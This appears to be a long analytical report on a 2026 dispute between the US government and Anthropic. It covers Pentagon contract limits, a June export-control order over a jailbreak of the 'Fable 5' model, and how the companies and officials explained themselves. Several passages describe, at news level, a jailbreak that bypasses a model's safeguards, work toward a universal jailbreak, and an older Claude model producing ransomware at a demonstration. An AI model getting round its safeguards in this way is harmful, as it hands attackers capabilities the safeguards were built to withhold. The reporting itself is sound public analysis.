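OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. It accepted the language that Anthropic had refused, allowing the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract still upheld similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The contract wording that OpenAI published relied heavily on existing rules. It barred the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. Department policy requires review and human judgement but does not ban such weapons, so a weapon that passed the review could be allowed under OpenAI's wording but forbidden under Anthropic's. OpenAI would also serve the models only from the cloud and keep its own safeguards running, which it said would prevent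 the models' use in autonomous weapons.

After criticism, OpenAI announced a revision in early March that expressly ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The change brought OpenAI's terms closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance and shows that the department would accept some explicit limits. By Michael's account, the department had also been "very close" to a deal with Anthropic. The remaining difference between the two sides may have been smaller than their public argument suggested.

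Amodei disagreed at the time. In an internal memo that leaked in March, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused the company and the department of lying about it. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won business from his company's defeat. But he had a reasonable point that outsiders could not check how the safeguards would work on classified systems.

The government has also tried to make "any lawful use" its normal condition for buying AI. Hegseth's January memorandum did this for the Defense Department. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many civilian agencies, released for comment a draft clause requiring suppliers to license their AI for any lawful government purpose. If adopted as drafted, it would prevent a developer from keeping Anthropic's two limits even in contracts with civilian agencies.

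### Who sets the limits on military use

The department's position rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funds or change the law, but the public has no vote on a company's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

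Michael raised a practical version of this worry. He testified that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael's objection to the arrangement was reasonable, because an officer facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a supplier's decision.

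The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. That reliance gives officials a good reason to care whether a supplier's terms are predictable. It also weakens the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, since a commander who believed that would have stopped using it at once.

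Anthropic declined to supply a product for two purposes, but did not claim a right to decide what the military does. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. The phrase "all lawful uses" also resolves less of the dispute than it seems to, because where the law is unclear, the executive's own lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful. Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not caught up. Leaving that judgement to a company is no more democratic, but a company's refusal removes only one tool, and the government can still buy another or ask Congress for clearer rules.

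Thayer agrees that a company may refuse a contract, and Lin agrees that the department may choose its suppliers and stop using Claude. The two sides disagree about what the government may do to a company after it refuses.

Michael argued on CNBC that the ban must extend to contractors because many of them develop weapons, and he could not rely on a product they were forbidden to use for that work. This is a fair reason to control which software is used in weapons contracts. But he said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development in general, while it was undisputed in the California case that Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two in dispute. He may have meant its ordinary commercial terms. Lin added that normal procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the department had not explained why they were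 inadequate.

Groups that often disagree about regulation have sided with Anthropic. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the California case. The technology industry's concern is more commercial. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. An early legal analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability but found that Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers.

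Anthropic's safety warnings came up in this dispute, as they had in the argument over Mythos. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to the company's own statements about the threats from frontier models. Those statements show that the models are powerful, but not that a supplier with two open restrictions is less trustworthy than one with none.

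### A possible link to the June order

The June order applied to the same company less than four months after Trump's post, which naturally raises the suspicion of a connection, but no court has ruled on the motives behind the order. The Commerce Department's stated reason was the risk from foreign military intelligence. Lin's finding of retaliation concerns only the actions of February and March.

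The Pentagon dispute may have made officials quicker to restrict Anthropic or less willing to believe its assurances. This is conjecture, though it fits some of the circumstances. The administration had already declared the company untrustworthy, and in both cases it imposed restrictions much broader than the danger it described.

Other circumstances make a single campaign against Anthropic less likely. By April, White House officials were discussing joint work on Mythos with Amodei, and NASA was starting to use the model. Commerce lifted its order within three weeks while the Pentagon kept its designation, so the two departments were at least willing to treat the company differently. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, yet the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month. That request suggests officials were concerned about cyber capabilities beyond Anthropic's, though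 it doesn't explain why Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request.

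## What companies said when they were restricted

Anthropic responded publicly within hours of receiving the June order. OpenAI explained its restriction two weeks later, in the post that introduced GPT-5.6. Anthropic published a longer account on 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Both companies did what the government wanted but criticised its methods. Anthropic also had to answer an accusation that its product was unsafe, whereas officials had not publicly alleged any specific flaw in OpenAI's model.

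### The statements side by side

The table compares Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, OpenAI's launch post and Anthropic's post on the return of Fable 5.

| | Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, 26 June | Anthropic, 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change for customers | Both models off for everyone; older models unaffected | GPT-5.6 goes first to "a small group of trusted partners" | Fable 5 returns the next day; Mythos 5 is back for some US organisations |
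| Legal source | An "export control directive" citing "national security authorities" | None; the limit is "at their request" | "Export controls", with no law named |
| Complies? | "We are complying with the government’s legal directive" | Yes, as a "short-term step" | Yes; it had "suspended access to both models for all users" |
| Disputes the facts? | Yes: the findings gave "no Mythos-specific uplift" | No | Yes: "it only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work" |
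| Disputes the process? | Yes: "This action does not adhere to those principles" | Yes: it should not become "the long-term default" | Only indirectly, by asking for "a durable, transparent process" |
| Compares rivals' models? | GPT-5.5, as able to do the same | Mythos Preview, as a competitor on a benchmark | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, as able to do the same |
| Apologises? | "We apologize for this disruption to our customers" | No | No; "grateful to our users for bearing with us" |
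| Proposes a rule? | Power to block releases under "a statutory process" | "A repeatable process for future model releases" | Regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers" |

Anthropic's statement did not mention either of the two export-control provisions the order relied on, so customers could not tell from it which legal power the government had used. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out that Anthropic also did not openly accuse the government of retaliation. The company was already making that accusation in court, though, over the Pentagon's actions.

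### From "misunderstanding" to "constructive resolution"

Anthropic ended its first statement by calling the order a "misunderstanding". That was an odd word, because Anthropic was disputing more than the facts. It had also argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the British MP Tom Tugendhat as saying that disabling the models for foreigners was "not a misunderstanding or a mistake" but a result of technology shaping warfare.

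Two weeks later, when the government restored Mythos 5 access for some US organisations, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was "pleased to see this progress". Fable 5, the model most customers had lost, was still unavailable. On 30 June Anthropic wrote of a "constructive resolution" and credited the government with working closely on the new classifier. It no longer complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, or that the order fell short of its principles.

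Anthropic did not soften its defence of the product in the same way. In its first statement in June, it named one rival model that could match the reported results, and by the end of the month it had a list of such models.

On 12 June Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its 30 June post disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The omission may not change the assessment of the risk, since weaker models could do the same in Anthropic's tests, but a customer who read only the first post would have thought the technique just found and fixed bugs.

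Anthropic also appears to have edited the first statement after publishing it. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had "reviewed the report". The sentence on Anthropic's page now refers to a report that "we believe is the basis" of the directive. The newer wording is more careful, which matters because Anthropic's factual defence on 12 June depended on having read the document that worried the government.

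### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI accepted the limit and objected to it in the same paragraph. It said such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It then argued that a limited preview was the best way to reach everyone else within weeks, which presented compliance as a business decision as well as a concession.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had no finding to rebut. It discussed its model's risks at length to explain its safeguards and phased release. OpenAI made its comparison with Mythos Preview to show that its model was as good as a rival's on a hacking benchmark, while Anthropic made its comparisons to show that its model had done nothing a rival's could not do.

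OpenAI asked for a settled procedure, as Anthropic had, but did not mention the order against Anthropic. Altman also told staff that the approved list was not a sustainable long-term arrangement, according to Quartz (2026). The administration allowed general release 13 days after the preview began, so the public criticism did not noticeably delay the release.

### What resellers told their customers

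Many customers first learned of the shutdown from the company that sold them access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) posted a service notice at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant helps programmers write code, added a note to its launch announcement. Vercel and Netlify, which host websites and pass developers' requests to AI models, published short notices.

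| Reseller | What customers lost | Explanation given | Apology | Word on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Both models, for "all users in all regions" | Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access, to comply with the US directive | No | None |
| GitHub (2026) | Fable 5 in every Copilot product | "Following Anthropic’s announcement" | Yes | None |
| Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* | Fable 5, for all users | Compliance with "the US Government's directive" | No | "We do not know if or when" |
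| Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) | Fable 5; requests "will fail until access is restored" | Anthropic suspended access | No | None |

Vercel, Netlify, GitHub and AWS all complied. None disputed the facts or the process, drew comparisons with other developers' models or proposed a rule. Vercel told customers that the government was responsible, while Netlify said only that Anthropic had suspended the model. GitHub linked to "Anthropic's position" instead of giving its own explanation. AWS was the most precise about who had done what, naming both the directive and Anthropic's request. It told customers that they could keep using other models "in full confidence" and, according to InfoQ (2026), added the news to its launch post.

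AWS did not tell customers that Amazon's own researchers had written the report behind the order. Amazon told reporters only that it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" about security risks and that it kept such discussions private. But *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who say its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak himself on a call about something else. White House officials then encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

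Amazon said more when Fable 5 was about to return. Its cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards. She judged that the model now gave adversaries no "significant new security capabilities". She praised Anthropic's openness but still did not mention Amazon's report. Her endorsement suggests that the people who found the bypass were satisfied with the fix, though Amazon also had a product to sell and a large investment in Anthropic to protect.

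The most practical notice came from Vercel on 1 July. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) told developers that the model had not changed but that the new classifiers might block ordinary coding and debugging. She advised them to set up a fallback model for those cases.

### The administration's account

The administration published no statement comparable to Anthropic's. It made its case publicly through posts by officials and advisers, and through anonymous briefings that focused on Anthropic's behavior.

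David Sacks gave the fullest account under his own name. In his post of 13 June, reported by Fortune (2026) the next day, he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes his complaint that Anthropic had always said safety "must be top priority". He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Tom's Hardware.

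Unnamed officials were harsher. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless in responding to problems with its release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source who knew the government's thinking described a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials also said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June. Fox Business reports that the government had told the company its release would be the first test of that executive order.

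Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suggested a commercial motive. In a post quoted by LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, she wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". Anthropic had recently filed to go public.

### Did Anthropic take the report seriously?

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. They also disagreed about whether Amodei was available. The official who spoke to Fox Business said Anthropic had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while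 a source close to the company said there was no retreat and that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The 90-minute deadline probably came with the phone call. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a short test message every minute, had access until 9:59 p.m.

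Sacks's accusation combined two requests, to fix the bypass and to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic did decline to withdraw the model before the letter arrived, since it was still on sale. It is much less clear whether the company refused to fix the bypass. According to Axios, a source who knew the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first answer was that this was "not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve anything. A company can think a report is exaggerated and still agree to repair the flaw. No developer could train, test and release a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon the demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

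Anthropic took the matter seriously after the order. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and Fox Business reports daily virtual meetings. The only public accounts of its behaviour before the order come from people on each side.

Some officials' remarks weakened their case. A source who knew the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Officials were also irritated that Anthropic had dismissed the Amazon report in its blog post and had enlisted an expert they considered a "radical Democrat", though neither complaint is relevant to whether a foreign military could misuse the model.

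Anthropic's side was inconsistent too. A source close to the company first told Axios that officials had known about the release and had not objected. Two days later, Axios reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had "explicit approval" to release Fable 5. None of these accounts quotes a document showing what the government said.

### The evidence officials claimed to have

Besides relying on Jassy's word, White House officials asked the NSA to help review the problem, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). The agency replied that it believed the model's safeguards could be stripped away. A White House official said this gave the administration "proof", according to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*.

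The NSA's opinion is the strongest support for the order in these accounts, because the agency has the relevant expertise and was already using Mythos. But the published description of its opinion is too vague to test. "Possible" could mean that the agency's experts had done it, or that they expected somebody eventually would, as Anthropic had publicly predicted. Fox Business went further, reporting that the bypass gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities. If so, Anthropic was badly wrong to describe the bypass as narrow. No published test supports the Fox Business report or the NSA's view.

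Accounts of other companies' part in the affair also changed as they spread. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called officials, while Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had all found a workaround. A call expressing concern is much weaker evidence than another workaround, and neither outlet names the five companies.

Officials also had an older grievance. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls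 before Fable 5 came out.

The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls because of the telecommunications company. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off access when asked, without any such threat. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in the talks about Fable 5.

This second motive fits the letter better than the jailbreak does. Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and he referred to "diversion risks" when he relaxed the order on 26 June. If distrust over the customer list was a large part of the reason for the order, Anthropic answered only part of the case against it that first weekend. Kessler's testimony to Congress in July did not show how much each concern influenced the order.

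### Four claims by Anthropic

**Weaker models could do the same.** Anthropic bases this claim on its own tests of eight other models. Outside experts have supported its view of the risk but have not reported repeating the tests. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. O'Brien reports that Stamos saw no factual basis for the order either. Jassy's comments to Bessent lend Anthropic some support, since he said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model.

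An administration official replied that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. That reply doesn't address Anthropic's claim, because GPT-5.5 could match the results Amazon got out of Fable 5 and still be far less dangerous than Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic is probably right about the results in the report, but the NSA was concerned about what else the bypass might release.

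**Anthropic said nobody knew of a universal jailbreak.** It was reporting its own tests and those of others, including the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms. These accounts don't contradict the claim as Anthropic worded it. However, SiliconANGLE reported that the British institute's head of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) had said on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. Three days later, Anthropic named the institute as one of its testers but didn't mention that progress. It did write that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, but "eventually" sounds more distant than what the British team had described. SiliconANGLE suggested that the team's work might have prompted the order, but most reports trace the order to a separate finding by Amazon.

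**Anthropic could not verify nationality in time.** This claim rests on the company's description of its own systems, not a test, but it is easy to believe. Consumer services rarely ask for citizenship, and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told users after the order to expect to have to prove theirs. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect such data, which also suggests that it had not been doing so before.

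The claim is less convincing for Mythos 5, which only a small number of known partners could use. Anthropic could have asked each of them which staff were foreign nationals. Even so, the partners would have needed records linking each user to a nationality, and after the order Greenberg Traurig was still advising companies to consider whether they needed such controls. When the government restored access to Mythos 5 for listed organisations, it exempted their foreign employees, which avoided the problem.

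Anthropic predicted that the standard would halt all new releases, which depended on the government applying it to everyone. If any narrow jailbreak justified a recall, Anthropic's conclusion would follow, because security experts cited by Herrera and Nolan say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. According to press reports in June, officials did insist on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

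The government never applied that standard across the industry. It let Fable 5 return with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, not all of them. According to Quartz, CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the administration cleared it in July, and both companies have released stronger models since. In the first days, an official had told Axios that only models at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. The prediction did not come true, although Anthropic could fairly say that this was because officials settled for less than they first demanded.

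### How others reacted

Willison introduced Anthropic's statement with "Well this is nuts". When his access finally ended, he got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 and a link to the company's statement, so developers' automated tools also displayed Anthropic's side of the story. Business users of GitHub Copilot could use Fable 5 only after an administrator had accepted 30-day data retention, which no other Claude model on the service required. Companies that relaxed their privacy rules in this way on the first day had the model for three days.

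Many security researchers took Anthropic's side, and some went further than the company. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to produce working ransomware at a demonstration that week. He concluded that the government should focus on protecting computer systems instead of policing models. His example supports Anthropic's argument that Fable 5 was not unusual, but it is also awkward for the company because it shows an older Claude model helping with an obviously harmful task.

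Some who supported Anthropic on the technical question did not support its conduct. Lawfare discussed the episode under the heading "Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence". Officials were making a similar criticism, though a company's poor manners would hardly justify cutting off its customers.

Rivals said little about the order. Sam Altman had not commented publicly on it by 18 June, according to Herrera and Nolan. The day before, he had sat next to Trump at the G7 summit while Amodei sat across the table. In these accounts, OpenAI first publicly criticized government control over access when its own model was restricted. One Amazon engineer said employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion.

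Investors treated the order as a sign of how Washington would deal with the whole industry. In Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said the government increasingly regarded frontier models as "strategic assets" and expected tight control of access to continue. SiliconANGLE said the uncertainty would almost certainly put off some investors and change the timing of Anthropic's share sale, which it expected in late summer or autumn. Anthropic had been valued at $965 billion in its most recent funding round. According to Freedom Bunker, it was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, so the order did no obvious lasting damage to investors' confidence.

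By the end of June, the administration had also softened its public language. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Lutnick had written on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Researchers normally use that word for whether a model follows its intended goals, which the dispute had not been about. Lutnick could present the return of Fable 5 as the government's achievement, and Anthropic could thank the government while maintaining that the original report had revealed nothing dangerous.

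## What shapes a company's public response

Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic largely stopped criticising the government's conduct but kept saying that the Amazon report revealed nothing dangerous. Secrecy rules and the law on share sales limited what it could say, but neither required it to change its tone. It had stronger commercial and political reasons to do so.

### Who must keep an export-control letter secret

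The confidentiality rules in the Export Control Reform Act bind officials. The Commerce Department must withhold licence applications, its decisions on them and companies' requests for advice, unless the secretary decides that publication is in the national interest. A congressional committee can obtain these records if its chair or senior minority member asks, but it can't normally publish what a company submitted in confidence.

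The act puts no matching duty on the company, which can usually publish its own letter. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, five days after the government notified it of the requirement. Anthropic described its letter within hours, but the text was still not public three days later.

A company may still prefer silence, because licence papers can reveal customers' names and technical weaknesses, and officials may resent seeing their letters in print. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June to Anthropic's chief compute officer reached Bloomberg. It said that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026), which made both Anthropic look cooperative and the department look effective.

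Anyone who officially receives classified information must hold a security clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and revealing it can be a crime. A cleared employee can't share it with uncleared colleagues or reporters. Anthropic could publish its own tests of rival models, but an employee who had seen classified evidence from the NSA could not have publicly explained any weaknesses in it. It isn't known whether the agency showed Anthropic any such evidence. The company's silence about the NSA's opinion is therefore not evidence that it agreed.

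### What a company may say before selling shares

On 1 June, eleven days before the order, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company needs for a public share sale. It gave no price or number of shares and said the sale would depend on market conditions. The announcement gave few details because Anthropic relied on Rule 135, which lets a company disclose a planned offering but strictly limits what it can say.

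The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares to the public before it files a registration statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can treat publicity that raises interest in the shares as an illegal offer. The SEC may then delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public, and Google added the text to its prospectus to reduce that risk.

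Another exception lets a company keep giving its customers the factual information it normally gives them. This covers a notice that a product is offline, but not a forecast of how the shutdown will affect revenue. A separate rule protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, if they don't mention the offering. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, so it had wide freedom in June to discuss a jailbreak. It had less freedom to answer the Pentagon official who accused it of caring about its "pre-IPO valuation", because defending the valuation could have looked like advertising the shares.

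The SEC allows companies to meet privately with large institutional investors before a filing, so these investors can hear more than the public. In August, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic was being frank with prospective investors about public hostility to AI.

From 26 October, Anthropic could make written offers only through its prospectus and a few other regulated documents. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading began the next day. Companies usually stay cautious for another 25 days, during which dealers must still give buyers the prospectus.

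None of this explains the softer tone at the end of June, because the same rules applied on 12 June, when Anthropic was openly critical.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus for its June listing. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's.

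A long risk disclosure is weak evidence of candour on its own. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. They have good reason to, because buyers can sue over a material omission and the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

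The table shows the June statements alongside passages reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026), Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

| Subject | Anthropic in June | Anthropic in the prospectus | Reported by |
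|---|---|---|---|
| The order | Disputed the facts and, at first, the process | Recounts the restrictions, the shutdown and the return | Mint |
| A repeat | Called the outcome a "constructive resolution" | Warns that similar actions could occur | Mint |
| Officials' motives | Made no open accusation of retaliation | Warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions | Stanciuc |
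| The cost of caution | Admitted that safeguards block some harmless work | Says safety measures "could slow our capability gains" against less careful rivals | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Knowing its users | Could not check nationality in time | Says customer verification differs between access channels | NDTV Profit |

The clearest difference is that the prospectus warns of another order. This does not contradict the June post, because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a customer who read only the post would have felt safer than an investor who read the prospectus. An order against Anthropic's newest models could also be expensive, because sales would fall while its bills for chips and servers stayed the same. More than 80% of the company's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and it has committed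 at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers.

Anthropic also describes restrictions that have not been imposed. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that new US rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China, require technical access controls or limit where it deploys models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. She adds that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

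In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for caution. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Zvi finds such passages brief and evasive. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That matches the argument Anthropic gave in February for dropping its pause pledge, so on this point it told investors much the same thing as it told the public.

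Anthropic's marketing to investors was more selective. The promotional video on its offering website has eleven chapters on subjects such as products, computing and safety research, but none has a title about government or regulation.

### Licences, customers and staff

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint. Its revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September, so those contracts were worth less than $350 million. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer, but it needed the Commerce Department's permission to sell its best models abroad. This may be why it sued over the Pentagon's designation but negotiated over the June order. The disputes also differed in substance, since Anthropic could resolve a complaint about a jailbreak with a new classifier, but not a demand to drop limits on military use.

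Anthropic's planned listing made a quick settlement more valuable because, as Semafor observed in June, it is hard to sell shares in a company when one of its main products is off the market. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to provoke the officials it was negotiating with, even while others attacked it. Fortune (2026) reported that on the weekend Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington, Hegseth posted that his department had thrown the company out "forever".

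Other pressures favoured speaking out. Foreign customers wanted to know whether they could rely on an American model, and a company that accepted the order without complaint would have worried them more. Anthropic couldn't honestly promise them that there would be no similar order in future. Open models handled 13% of the text at the reseller Vercel in April and more than half in August, Hürriyet Daily News reports, a sign that customers can switch easily. The order may have contributed to the shift, but price is a simpler explanation, and Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there.

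Semafor also says that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House improved the company's standing with the engineers it wants to hire. The order barred some of Anthropic's own staff from the models because they were foreign nationals. Staff opinion therefore gave the company a reason to keep protesting at the end of June, but it did the opposite.

Investors have less power over what Anthropic says in public than they would at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors. But investors could still refuse to buy shares in the first place, so their opinion mattered most before the listing.

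### What companies say in private

Companies with access to senior officials can complain privately. Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick before OpenAI announced the limited preview, and Amodei had dinner with President Trump a few weeks before Anthropic's public filing. Mint reports the dinner but not what the two men said.

American law requires companies to disclose little about their contacts with government. Companies that lobby must report each quarter how much they spent, which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted, but not what they asked for. A chief executive's dinner with the president may not appear in these reports at all.

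A company's general statements about regulation do not fill that gap, because a company can support regulation in general and still lobby hard against a particular rule. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker.

### Two theories of crisis speech

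W. Timothy Coombs, a communication researcher, developed situational crisis communication theory. It sorts crises by how much the public blames the company: those in which the company is a victim, for example of a false rumour; accidents, such as an equipment failure; and crises the company could have prevented, which are the most damaging. Coombs advises a company to accept more responsibility as the blame grows, from denying a false rumour to apologising and compensating people for a preventable harm. People blame a company more if it has had earlier crises.

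Researchers test the theory mainly by giving people invented news stories and measuring their opinion of the company. In 2016 Liang Ma and Mengqi Zhan combined the results of many such studies. They found a strong link between blame and a worse reputation, but using the response the theory recommends improved reputation much less. So the theory is better at explaining how a reputation is damaged than how to repair it.

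Coombs's theory predicts different responses to the June order depending on whose account people believed. If they believed the government had misunderstood the evidence, they would see Anthropic as a victim, and it should inform customers and contest the government's claim. If they believed David Sacks, who said Anthropic had refused to fix a known flaw, they would see the crisis as preventable, and Anthropic should apologise and offer a remedy. Anthropic's first statement fits the victim's role, since it apologised for the disruption but not for the safeguards. By 30 June it had also supplied a remedy, the new classifier, while still denying that there had been much to fix. Coombs advises against combining denial with concessions because people may find the mixture unconvincing.

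William Benoit's image repair theory applies when someone believes that a company is responsible for an offensive act. The company can then deny the accusation, evade responsibility, make the act seem less bad, correct the problem or apologise. Benoit and others support the theory mostly with case studies. In one, Benoit judged that Exxon's attempts to shift blame after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 failed. Researchers in such studies usually know the outcome before they judge the company's statements. These types of response are also so broad that nearly any statement fits one of them.

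Benoit's theory does explain one difference between the companies. Anthropic had an accusation to answer, so it minimised the finding and corrected the problem, while OpenAI had little to repair. The theory also allows for a company addressing several audiences, as Anthropic did on 30 June when it thanked officials and reassured customers in the same post.

Researchers developed both theories largely by studying companies that were responding to the public or the press. In this case the accuser was the government, which could cut off access to the product again by letter, so Anthropic had a reason to be polite whatever the public thought.

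### Apple in 2016 and Nvidia in 2025

In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter to customers. He called the demand unprecedented and said it threatened customers' security, but he praised the FBI's professionals and said he believed their intentions were good.

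Cook could refuse openly because the court gave Apple several days to respond and iPhones stayed on sale throughout, whereas Anthropic had to comply at once or risk prosecution. Apple was also defending its promise of privacy to every customer, which made a public fight good for its brand, although in a Pew survey that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not. The government dropped the case in March after someone else helped the FBI get into the phone, so the outcome can't be credited to Cook's letter.

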